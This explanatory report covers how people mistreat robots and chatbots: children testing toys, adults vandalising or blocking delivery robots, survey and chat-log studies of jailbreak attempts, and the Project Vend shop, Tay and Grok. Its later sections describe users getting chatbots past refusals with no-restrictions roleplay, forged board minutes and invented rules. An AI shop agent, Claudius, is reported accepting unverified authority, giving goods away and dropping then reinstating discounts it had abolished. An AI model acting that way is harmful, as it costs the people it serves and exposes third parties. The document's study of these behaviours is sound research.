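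Many of the 13 chatbots scored lower as the child kept asking. Another language model rated every answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, fit to the child's age and emotional support, and the largest drop after the first answer was 0.959 points. Telling a chatbot that it was talking to a child of 7 to 11 raised its scores but did not reliably slow the decline. None of the 13 is among the strongest chatbots available today.

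Most of the decline came from stock refusals and fading emotional support, not from chatbots giving in and supplying harmful material. So a child who asks about self-harm several times, perhaps out of fear, is more likely to get a cold refusal than a dangerous answer. The Curio toys had the opposite problem, because they stayed warm but never set a limit.

### Do older children test differently?

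Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of how children treat chatbots as human, and sorted the behaviour by age. Children from preschool to adolescence quizzed chatbots about their preferences, tested their knowledge and were polite to them. Children confided secrets only from about age 7, and only in middle childhood did they give up on a chatbot for good after repeated failures. Deliberate abuse, such as insulting or manipulating a chatbot to provoke an emotional response, appeared only from about age 12.

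The finding about abuse is weak because it rests on a single study of 13- to 17-year-olds, which drew on Reddit posts and interviews. All the children who called the Curio toys ugly and dumb were 11 or younger, and children aged 5 to 9 punched the robot in Osaka. The review could not have included either case, because it covered only chatbots built on large language models and stopped collecting studies in August 2025.

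The setting may explain the pattern better than age does. Most of the reviewed studies were short and educational, often with adults close by, whereas teenagers posting on Reddit describe what they do on their own. Few of the studies included preschoolers, so the review provides little evidence about the youngest group.

Jayathilake and Ma connect deliberate abuse with the abstract social reasoning that the psychologist Jean Piaget said develops at around 12. This may hold for long, planned manipulation, but Elias was at most 11 when he kept up his college and pre-K joke for several turns, correcting the toy each time it missed the insult. A fair test of the effect of age would give six-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds the same toy with no adults in the room.

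## Adults who obstruct delivery robots as a prank, as vandalism or in protest

Adults also block and kick robots, and some do it because they want the robots gone, a motive that no child in the Osaka mall gave. They had many opportunities in 2026 because anyone on foot can reach a delivery robot.

### Paint, tape and traffic cones in Sheffield

Starship Technologies, whose six-wheeled robots carry food orders in several British cities, began a trial with Uber Eats in Sheffield in about March 2026. Within a week, local media were reporting damage to the robots in the suburb of Meersbrook, according to iXBT.com (2026), a Russian technology site citing the British site Silicon UK. People had painted a demand on the robots that they get off the street, stuck reinforced tape to them and bent the pole of the flag that makes them easier to see. Residents also put traffic cones behind robots at their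 charging stations, which trapped the robots until someone moved the cones but left nothing to repair.

Residents were worried about jobs and about the number of cameras on the robots, and one local business owner asked what a private company would do with the data. But the owner was explaining a worry rather than admitting involvement, and the slogan is the only direct evidence of what the painters wanted. The slogan reads like a protest, but the flagpole could have been bent by someone with no opinion about robots.

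Starship withdrew the robots in August. The company said that the pilot had ended and that it would review the results before deciding whether to return (Retail Gazette, *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial*, 2026). Starship called the vandalism disappointing but denied that it had influenced the decision to withdraw. iXBT.com reported no arrests.

The company's account is plausible. The reported damage began in the first week, yet the trial ran for months afterwards, and Starship's robots still work in other British cities. But if vandalism had driven the company out, it would be unwise to admit it, since that would encourage people in the next city. The trial could also have ended on schedule but gone badly enough that nobody wanted to repeat it. Figures for repairs and completed deliveries would help settle the matter, as would a decision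 by Starship to return.

### A protester and some kickers in Philadelphia

Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor arrested in October, damaged nothing. She told PhillyVoice that she had been standing in front of Uber Eats robots for months whenever she had the time (*A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, 2026). The robots, made by Avride, had arrived in the city in March. On the day of her arrest, she was leaving a flu-shot appointment when she saw one and stepped into its path.

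Police arrived at around 1:16 pm after a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot", according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026). Marvin said she had been there "quite a long time" by then. Officers asked her several times to let the robot finish its delivery. When she refused, they handcuffed her and gave her a violation notice for disorderly conduct. In the account Tech Times UK relayed, police did not name the caller, so it is unclear whether Uber or Avride asked for help.

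Marvin says she is protesting against corporations that replace delivery workers to increase their profits. She also likes the conversations that start when she blocks a robot, and says she takes care to leave room for pedestrians. Wilkins reports that Marvin plans to dispute the charge in court and keep demonstrating. She gave her reason to several reporters under her own name and had been blocking robots for months. Few pranksters would do either, so her case is much better evidence of motive than a slogan on a robot.

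Other people in Philadelphia were rougher. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that someone sat on a robot during a delivery in March, and someone else wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Eighteen days after the launch, around midnight on a Saturday, somebody kicked a robot over. Chebanenko (2026), in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*, adds that it took two kicks and that the pair responsible eventually set the robot back on its wheels. Because they left no slogan and righted the robot, this was more likely a prank than a protest, though a risky one, since each robot costs about $10,000.

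Uber did not answer the newspaper's question about why that robot was still out two hours after the service was supposed to close. Police said they were not investigating either incident, but that people who interfere with the robots could face a criminal mischief charge or a code violation, depending on the damage and the circumstances.

Philadelphia police arrested Marvin, who had damaged nothing, but did not look for the people who had kicked over an expensive machine. This was probably because the kickers had gone, while Marvin was still there when officers arrived and refused to move when told to. The caller had reported criminal mischief, the charge that police had mentioned for vandals, but the officers chose disorderly conduct. They seem to have punished her for refusing to move rather than for harming the robot.

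### How common attacks are, and why people do it

Nobody seems to publish a count of attacks on delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) lists American cases from the past year, including a crowd that surrounded and pounded a robot in Los Angeles and a man who tried to throw one off a bridge in Miami. Such a list shows that attacks happen in many cities, but not how many deliveries pass without trouble, since those don't make the news.

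Most encounters are probably uneventful. Philip Dames, a mechanical engineer at Temple University in Philadelphia, saw "the whole spectrum" of reactions in the first weeks, but said most people barely gave the robots a second glance (Byrne, 2026, *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia*). In one hour with a single robot, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recorded a man patting it and telling it he loved it, and a woman muttering that it was creepy.

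Some people get in a robot's way as a harmless joke. Byrne describes how Meg Saligman, who founded an art installation in Philadelphia, ran ahead of an Uber Eats robot so that a pink art robot with a lolling tongue could confront it. Saligman did roughly what Marvin does, but only for a few seconds, and nobody called the police. The delivery robot steered around the obstruction.

Press reports and the attackers' own videos are almost the only evidence of why people attack robots in the street, and the videos are hard to interpret. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement, with a caption about protecting the world from AI. The video drew nearly 2.5 million views. The men may have meant the caption, or they may have chosen it to attract views.

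In an interview with Billy Penn (2026), a Philadelphia news site, Lindsay Ouellette described an experiment she ran as a doctoral student at Temple. She compared two reasons for kicking a robot. The moral reason was that the robot seemed to deserve it because it was malfunctioning or in the way. The instrumental reason was a $100 reward. She had expected the malfunction to provoke more abuse, but the reward mattered far more. Giving the robot human-like features did not protect it.

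These experiments fit the Sacramento video if an audience motivates people the way money does. They explain less about people who kick a robot at midnight, when nobody is paying them or watching. Ouellette also questioned people who had kicked a robot in her study, not people who had done it in the street. Her adviser, Donald Hantula, explains much of the damage more simply. He said that some people vandalise whatever is around, and that without robots they would have picked bus stops and street signs.

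People with the same complaint can respond very differently. Marvin is fed up with delivery robots but gives them back. A man in Berkeley, California, who told police in 2019 that he was sick of the robots on the city's streets, had put one in the trunk of his car, Berkeleyside (2019) reported. Police traced the $2,500 robot by GPS to a parked car, and knew they had the right one when the robot moved on command and they heard it in the trunk.

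### Should police treat obstruction like damage?

Marvin's legal defence is the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly. Blocking a robot can express an opinion, but that does not make it legal everywhere. American courts generally let police enforce a rule against blocking a path if they enforce it regardless of the message. Marvin would therefore benefit from showing that police arrest only protesters and leave pranksters alone. Her best example is the person who sat on a robot in March, but it is not a strong one because that person had presumably left before any officer could give an order.

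The argument over public space, which does not depend on free speech, is that the companies run a private business on pavements the public pays for. Wilkins asks who is supposed to keep the way clear for the robots. *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) reports that ministers let British streets become a "test ground" for robots amid lobbying by Starship. The robots also cause accidents. In March, robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

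Complaining about delivery robots through official channels can be difficult. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reports that a robot hit Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind, and she kicked it by reflex, not as a prank or protest. When she tried to report the collision, nobody seemed to know which agency, if any, took complaints. A city that gives people no way to complain should expect some of them to protest by confronting the robots directly.

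Obstructing a delivery robot also harms the customer, who has done nothing wrong. One of Marvin's online critics said that stopping a robot from bringing people medicine was a crime. The Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia deliver for restaurants, so a delay usually means a cold meal, but the objection would be serious for a robot carrying an urgent prescription. One person who delays a robot for a few minutes does little harm, but fifty people doing it every day could close the service. That would end a legal service without a vote or a court ruling, though protesters might consider it a success.

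State law also favours the company. A 2020 Pennsylvania statute treats delivery robots as pedestrians, so they are entitled to use the sidewalk. Marvin told Sottile she had thought she had "more rights than the robot". She may still be right, because permission to use a sidewalk does not obviously include a right to make other people step aside, and pedestrians are normally expected to walk round someone standing in their way.

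Police have responded more gently when a robot was in the way. Moritz's *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* describes a delivery robot in Arizona that rolled into the middle of a SWAT operation and kept going despite repeated orders to leave. Officers contacted DoorDash, and a technician took the robot away in a truck. Officers facing a peaceful protester could also contact the company and ask it to reroute the robot, which would get the meal delivered and end the obstruction.

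After people interfered with a driverless car in San Francisco, a commentator named Talbott told KEYT that police should deal "very strictly" with such cases, at least at first, whether people were playing games or trying to do harm. An early, firm response might discourage imitators. But if standing in front of a robot carries the same penalty as smashing it, someone already blocking one has less reason not to smash it.

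Road protests raise the same problem with much more at stake. When prosecutors considered false imprisonment charges against people who had shut down the Golden Gate Bridge, one critic told KQED that heavy penalties would have a "chilling effect on speech". Another pointed to an earlier blockade of the Bay Bridge, after which 78 arrested protesters were paying one person a small sum for a medical bill blamed on the delay. Restitution ties the penalty to the loss. Marvin would owe somebody the price of a late lunch, while the men in Sacramento would owe a company for its robot. The large difference between those losses is a good reason not to treat obstruction like damage. Officers can still make protesters move on without treating them as vandals.

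### Getting bystanders to step in

Passers-by can sometimes tell the person to stop when police and retreating robots cannot. A 2018 laboratory experiment tested whether a robot can encourage bystanders to step in. Forty-eight participants worked on a memory task and watched another person, who was secretly helping the researchers, mistreat a robot. The robot had acted either sympathetic or indifferent to the participant's performance on the task. It responded to the abuse by ignoring it, shutting down or reacting emotionally. Most participants stepped in to help.

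The result is encouraging, but it is better evidence of people's willingness to help than of how a robot should ask for help. The two attitudes and three reactions make six combinations, with about eight participants for each if the researchers divided them evenly, which is too few to identify the best one confidently. The participants had also spent time with the robot before anyone mistreated it. A pedestrian may see a delivery robot for only a few seconds, and may be facing a drunk stranger instead of a fellow participant in a quiet room.

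The Business Times reported that Jag Gonzalez, 28, found a delivery robot face down on a sidewalk in Los Angeles and, without being asked, set it upright and sent it on its way. Three hours later he saw a man kicking the same robot and tried to stop him, but the man crouched down, told the robot "You suck" and kicked it again.

People who answer a robot's call for help may also side against it. The crowd in Los Angeles joined in the attack, and when news of Marvin's arrest spread online, one commenter wrote that she should have destroyed the robot. Bystanders would probably be most useful with someone like Marvin, who is sober, does no damage and wants to talk. They might not persuade her to move, but she would get the public argument about delivery robots that she says she wants.

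## Adults who try to get past a chatbot's refusals

Chatbot users have told researchers much more about their behavior than people who kick over delivery robots have. They have answered survey questions about jailbreaks, posted their attempts online, given hour-long interviews and agreed to have their conversations published. Estimates of how many people try to get past refusals range from under 1% to more than a quarter, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

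### A quarter of weekly users in a British survey

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 British adults, a sample that closely matched the country in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. They questioned these regular users in more detail and kept 906 responses after dropping people who rushed, failed a check question or turned out not to use chatbots.

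The survey first asked people whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to give them an answer or do a task. It asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it "intentionally refused to at first", and then asked those who had tried why they did so. The survey did not use the word "jailbreak", because people can attempt one without knowing the term.

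In all, 231 people said they had tried to get past a refusal, 114 of them once and 117 several times. Grosse and Ebert describe this as "over a quarter", or 28%, which is the share of the 834 people whose answers to the first question they report. It is 25.5% of all 906 users. The rate is more revealing among the 351 people who had met a refusal, about two-thirds of whom had tried to get past one. Most of the people who had never tried had never met a refusal.

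If 36% of British adults used chatbots weekly and a quarter of those users had attempted a jailbreak, then about 9% of British adults had attempted one by mid-2024. The true figure was probably a little higher, since the survey left out people who used chatbots less often.

Here, "attempted a jailbreak" includes some very mild behaviour. One respondent had persisted because the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Another 47 people said they had noticed a refusal because the chatbot showed an error, and some of those errors may have been ordinary faults. The questions could also miss real jailbreaks, because someone who always opened with a jailbreak and so never met a refusal would have answered no to the first question and skipped the second.

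### Three motives, about equally common

Of the 231 people who tried, 129 said they wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. People could give several reasons. The totals imply that 126 people chose one of the three, 65 chose two and 38 chose all three, while the remaining two presumably gave only a reason of their own. (The paper counts 191 people as having one motive, but seems to have included the 65 who chose two.) Nearly half had mixed motives, and no single motive explains most attempts.

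People often have innocent reasons for wanting information that a chatbot has refused to give. One respondent was writing a book with a chatbot's help and ran into trouble over a gory scene. A nurse might ask about the lethal dose of a medicine, or a worried parent about the drugs teenagers take. But someone planning to poison a person could also truthfully choose "to obtain desired information" as their reason.

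The survey therefore provides almost no evidence of how many people had harmful aims. The possible answers were fun, information, exploration and "other", so anyone planning a crime would have had to volunteer it under "other". Few people would do so, even anonymously. The 120 people who chose information are not an upper limit on misuse either, because some people hurt others for fun and could have chosen that answer instead.

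Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried to get past a chatbot's refusals (168 of 520 men, or 32%, compared with 60 of 380 women, or 16%). People who rated themselves as good with chatbots had also tried more often, as had very new and very long-standing users. Age made no reliable difference.

Grosse and Ebert put these traits into a regression, which weighs several traits at once, and found that none of them predicted who would try. This is surprising given the gap between men and women. They say that overlap between some of the traits may have affected the result, since people who are good with technology tend to be good with chatbots too. Gender alone would also be a poor guide, because a company that treated every man as a likely jailbreaker would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

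Grosse and Ebert ask whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking". That description fits the 129 people who chose exploration, but is less apt for someone who only wanted an answer. They also warn that innocent curiosity can do damage at work, where an employee might get a company chatbot to reveal client or payroll data.

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes a motive that the survey did not list. Some social media users try to jailbreak accounts they suspect of being bots, in order to expose them. A successful jailbreak shows publicly that the account is a bot, and mistakenly trying it on a person does little harm.

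### Trickery in ChatGPT's first weeks

When ChatGPT was new, tricking it was a fairly small part of how people played with it. For *Interrogating AI* (2025), Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng collected 10,866 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all posted on or before January 9, 2023, and drew a random sample of 372. They had started with the 200 most-commented posts, but found these were mostly about the same few controversies.

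They classed 201 of the 372 posts (54%) as playful, meaning that the interaction had no practical purpose outside the chat itself. They then sorted the playful posts into six kinds, and a post could belong to more than one:

- Reflecting (62 posts): asking ChatGPT for its "opinions", for example on whether AI would take over.
- Jesting (49): asking for nonsense, such as a report on a World Cup held on the moon.
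- Imitating (44): asking it to play a part, or to write a cat's CV.
- Challenging (37): testing its abilities, for instance by asking whether 27 is a prime number. It said yes.
- Tricking (27): deceiving it, mostly to get round its restrictions.
- Contriving (11): asking it to invent something, such as a new colour.

Tricking appeared in 13% of the playful posts and 7% of the whole sample. Challenging was more common, and it resembles the children's quizzes and impossible sums more than it resembles a jailbreak.

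Some posts in the other groups also involved tricks. One user told ChatGPT to pretend it had no restrictions and then asked for its biggest pet peeve. It answered, "people who don't follow the rules." The researchers classified the post as "reflecting," which is reasonable because the user used the jailbreak only to ask a harmless question.

Another reason the count of 27 is probably low is that the researchers replaced any post that its author had deleted or that Reddit had marked "not safe for work", and many jailbreakers want sexual content. People are also more likely to post a conversation that made them laugh than one that helped them commit fraud, though the fraud would not have met the definition of playful anyway.

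Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng ended their study period on January 9 because OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions that day. Users would have met more refusals afterwards, so tricks to get past them may have become more common. The study covers a few weeks when the technology was new, and today's users may play with it quite differently.

### What the enthusiasts said

Inie and colleagues did their 28 interviews at about the same time. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each one to suggest others. Several were professionals who worked for companies including Microsoft, Google and Scale AI, while one did inventory at a weed farm. Most of the interviewees attacked models simply for fun.

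One interviewee said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described getting trapped for an hour or two in something they had not really meant to try. A third could not get ChatGPT to write a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, a Tolkien character, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. ChatGPT instead wrote a story in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged, which the interviewee found more entertaining than a fight.

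Others had more serious reasons. One worried that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, believed he could keep ever more powerful AI under control, and wanted people to see that safeguards "break down immediately" when a clever opponent attacks them. Some did it for their careers. One of them gave the "banal answer" of hoping somebody would hire them to do it. Others enjoyed the attention. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

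The researchers used these interviews to define the activity, which they call red teaming, by five features. It seeks out limits, it is non-malicious, and people do it without automated tools. It is a team effort, because people borrow and improve each other's prompts. It also requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work.

The "non-malicious" part is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited people who posted their jailbreaks publicly and also made open sharing part of the definition. That excludes anyone who jailbreaks in secret, whatever their motive. The study would probably miss most malicious users for the same reason that a study of a lock-picking club would miss most burglars.

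The researchers stopped at 28 interviews partly because the later ones added little that was new. This suggests they had covered the open community well. That community was small, and one member thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were active in it.

Someone may also write a jailbreak out of curiosity and post it publicly as a joke, and a stranger can then copy it to cause harm. One interviewee who had published a collection of jailbreaks received a complaint along these lines from a reader, who wished the collection had never been published.

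"Limit-seeking" is a better description of the people interviewed, but it probably doesn't fit most people who use a jailbreak. An enthusiast is attracted by the refusal and may lose interest once the model complies, whereas the refusal was an obstacle for the 120 people in the British survey who wanted information. People who want information are much more common than enthusiasts in records of real conversations.

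### How common jailbreaks are in real conversations

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on people's later accounts. The most useful public collection, WildChat, comes from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. Visitors did not need an account but had to agree to have their conversations published.

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) searched about a million of these conversations, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts. Many users had copied such prompts word for word from the internet. The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times, sent by at most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of the 204,736 internet addresses in the collection. These figures understate jailbreaking overall because they leave out every jailbreak that people wrote themselves.

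Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) used a much broader test of what counts as a jailbreak attempt in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They pooled 2.2 million conversations from WildChat and five other sources, and counted an attempt whenever software scored the user's side as toxic, meaning that it contained sexual, hateful, threatening or similar language. By that measure, about 5% of the conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded, meaning that the chatbot's side was toxic too.

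Creo and colleagues chose to ignore intent because it is hard to measure, so their test counts swearing at a chatbot as a jailbreak and misses a polite request for something dangerous. The result also depends on which toxicity detector is used. When Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors on WildChat, 10.5% of users' messages were flagged by at least one, but only 3.7% by both. Creo and colleagues' main finding, that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversation, may therefore show only that rude messages are no more complex than polite ones.

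A third group used a definition closer to the usual meaning of "jailbreak". In *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues studied how people revise their requests for stories in a larger version of WildChat. They had a language model label each request and told it to mark a jailbreak only if the user told the chatbot to override its restrictions. Asking for a sex scene was not enough. About 7% of revisions were to requests that contained a jailbreak. This figure covers only stories and gives extra weight to people who revise a lot.

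| Source | What counts as an attempt | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Ever trying to get something a chatbot had refused | 25.5% of 906 weekly users |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sending one of seven well-known prompts | At most 0.6% of 204,736 internet addresses |
| Creo and colleagues | Writing something that software scores as toxic | 5.0% of 2.2 million conversations |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Telling the chatbot to override its restrictions in a request for a story | 7.0% of 165,846 changes to requests |

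Many users can have tried a jailbreak even if few conversations contain one. Suppose each user has 200 conversations a year, and one user in four tries a jailbreak once. Only one conversation in 800 would contain an attempt. A company can use the share of users to estimate how many of its customers have ever tried, but it needs the share of conversations to decide how many messages to check.

WildChat probably exaggerates how often people try to get past refusals on ordinary services. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) says that anonymous public sites typically attract more attempts than commercial ones, and people who want to break a rule have an obvious reason to prefer a site without accounts. However, OpenAI has found that WildChat predicts how often OpenAI's own models misbehave in real use to within a factor of about three, on average. That finding is about the models' behaviour, not the users',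 but it suggests that the collection is not wildly unusual.

All these conversations are also old. Even the 2026 research on WildChat covers conversations with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and o1-mini, which have long had successors. AI companies have current logs but keep most of them private, so outsiders cannot tell whether attempts have become more or less common.

### A few people try again and again

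A small number of heavy users probably account for a large share of the attempts. Zhao and colleagues report that 211 users sent the most frequent of the seven prompts 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. A more famous prompt had 531 users, who sent it about four times each.

Deshmukh and colleagues found an even more lopsided pattern when they grouped each story request and its revisions into a series. The typical user had one series, while the most active had 5,560, or 23% of all the series in the study. This count includes stories with and without jailbreaks, so it is better evidence of uneven use of the site than of uneven jailbreaking.

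According to *Do Anything Now* (2023), 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreak prompts online between December 2022 and August 2023 did so only once, while a few posted them on several platforms.

The figures for heavy users need some caution because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, and one person can appear under several addresses. Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses that had sent nearly identical requests, but this could also merge strangers who had copied the same prompt from a forum, as jailbreakers often do. Some heavy users may not be people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in activity late in the collection period, and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the traffic that did not look like conversation.

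The heavy users often wanted erotica. Three of the seven prompts Zhao and colleagues tracked have names that refer to sexual content, and those account for about two-thirds of the recorded uses. Of the story requests, 44% were explicit, a category that also includes fetishes and crude humour about bodies. The models refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 2% of the others.

Some people like reading the same kind of story many times. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) describe "infinite story demanders", who ask for versions of one story over and over, sometimes for months. They argue that dissatisfaction explains some of this, but that much of it comes from the pleasure of endless variation. Refusals don't seem to be the main cause either. Deshmukh and colleagues found that series of explicit requests ran about one and a half times as long as other series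 by the same users, even when the chatbot had refused nothing.

This makes persistence an ambiguous sign. A reader of erotic fiction who pastes the same jailbreak at the start of every conversation may send it a hundred times and look like a determined attacker. Unless the stories involve children or real people, that reader is breaking a company's rules without hurting anyone. But a person planning a serious crime might need only one answer.

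### Jailbreaks come early and insults come late

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are typically an up-front strategy, not a reaction to a refusal. Of the series of story requests that contained a jailbreak, 83% had one in the opening request. This figure counts series, not people, so the heaviest users could be responsible for much of it. Some people may also have started a story with a jailbreak because the chatbot had refused an earlier one.

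Refusals did prompt some people to repeat their requests. Of the sensitive requests that came after a refusal, 17% repeated the previous text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that came after an ordinary answer. People who repeated a request after an ordinary answer presumably wanted another version of the story. Perhaps half of the repeats after a refusal would therefore have happened anyway.

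*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. Jailbreaks were concentrated in the user's first message, while insults and threats appeared later and built up as the conversation went on. The paper treats this difference in timing as a way to separate "premeditated misuse" from frustration.

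The timing is good evidence of premeditation but poor evidence of misuse, since someone who opens a chatbot to try a funny prompt from Reddit has also planned ahead. The other half of the interpretation is more convincing, because we would expect people to become more insulting over a conversation if the chatbot keeps disappointing them. Joon gave much the same reason for wanting to punish his toy, which "did not listen".

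## Jokes that cost money or hurt people: an AI shopkeeper, Tay and Grok

About half of the British chatbot users who had tried to get past a refusal said they did it for entertainment. A joke in a private chat rarely does any harm, but people have played similar jokes on AI systems that could spend money or post in public. The results ranged from a bankrupt snack shop to millions of sexualised pictures, many showing people who had no part in the joke.

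### The shopkeeper that gave away a PlayStation

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put one of them in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat app, with instructions to make a profit. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, did the physical work.

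Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who "immediately tried to get it to misbehave", according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claudius refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but staff talked it into giving them numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal popular in the office. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost.

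Anthropic then switched to newer models and made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also showed Claudius what each item had cost, let it collect payment before ordering, and added an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The shop began to make money, though perhaps despite Cash's management. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that after Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful had made them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

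It is hard to say how much the changes helped, because the staff had also grown tired of asking for deals. Some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new manager, and Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic says these employees were having fun and helping to red team the shop. When they lost interest, Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal newsroom to try.

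Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted the trial in November 2025, described it in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Claudius kept to the rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, sent more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually declared a day when everything was free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told Claudius it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

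After a week, the journalists got the improved version, with Seymour Cash in charge. For a while, it turned down requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged document that gave the business's purpose as bringing "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's powers. Cash accepted both documents, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversation grew too long for the model to take all of it into account. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that runs such tests, added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. Both points may be true, but neither version could check whether people who claimed authority really had it, which would be a weakness even in a short conversation. A company that let such an agent pay its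 suppliers could lose far more than $1,000 to the same forgery. Graham described everything that broke as something to fix, though Stern's article does not list particular repairs.

The loss was also limited. In Anthropic's own shops, Claudius could not pay for anything without a person's help. If the newsroom trial worked the same way, someone allowed the PlayStation purchase.

### Tay, which repeated whatever people told it to

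Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the personality of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Tay was meant to entertain people and learn from talking to them. It posted abuse within hours, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after its release. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) recounts that by then Tay had denied the Moon landings and written that Hitler was right.

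Users needed no technical skill to cause this. Tay had a "repeat after me" game, in which it posted whatever the user had just said. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried and failed to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, then told it to repeat one. In another game, Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a comment, so people sent it pictures of Hitler.

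Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", which was only partly right. BuzzFeed News describes individuals who saw that Tay would say almost anything and joined in. Word then spread on 4chan and 8chan, message boards known for pranks and provocation, where people shared screenshots and explained how to use the repeating game. The coordination seems to have been mainly people passing on this trick, and it is unclear how much of the abuse came from the boards.

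It is also unclear how much Tay learned. BuzzFeed News says that it absorbed hate speech and began to produce it unprompted, but many of the worst examples came from the repeating game, in which Tay repeated sentences on command without learning anything. The difference affects what Microsoft should have done, because it could have removed the game in minutes, while a bot that picks up its users' opinions is much harder to make safe.

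The joke also affected people other than those provoking Tay. Tay used expletives to describe Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had already been the target of a long harassment campaign. Quinn wrote that any designer who had not asked "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said it was "deeply sorry". It said it had filtered and stress-tested Tay before release, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. Microsoft switched Tay back on a week later, but soon took it offline again.

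Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft had no excuse for being surprised. They say nobody can predict what software that learns from the public will do, so its developers should expect bad behaviour even if they don't know what kind. They think staff should have watched Tay closely enough to keep offensive tweets from the public. That would have been a big job, because Tay posted about 93,000 tweets. If nearly all came in those first 16 hours, that is almost 100 a minute, and at ten seconds a tweet, about 16 people would have had to be reading at any moment. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, or it could have let Tay talk to fewer people.

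Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot XiaoIce had 20 million registered users in China and had caused no such trouble. But Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which was already notorious for harassment. Anyone who got Tay to say something shocking on Twitter had an audience.

### Grok and the pictures of undressed people

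The chatbot Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and a user could ask it to alter a photograph of someone else. It would then post the result publicly.

The problem was publicly known long before it became a craze. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind fake intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would remove women's clothes from photos in public on X. That August, xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material, according to TechSpot.

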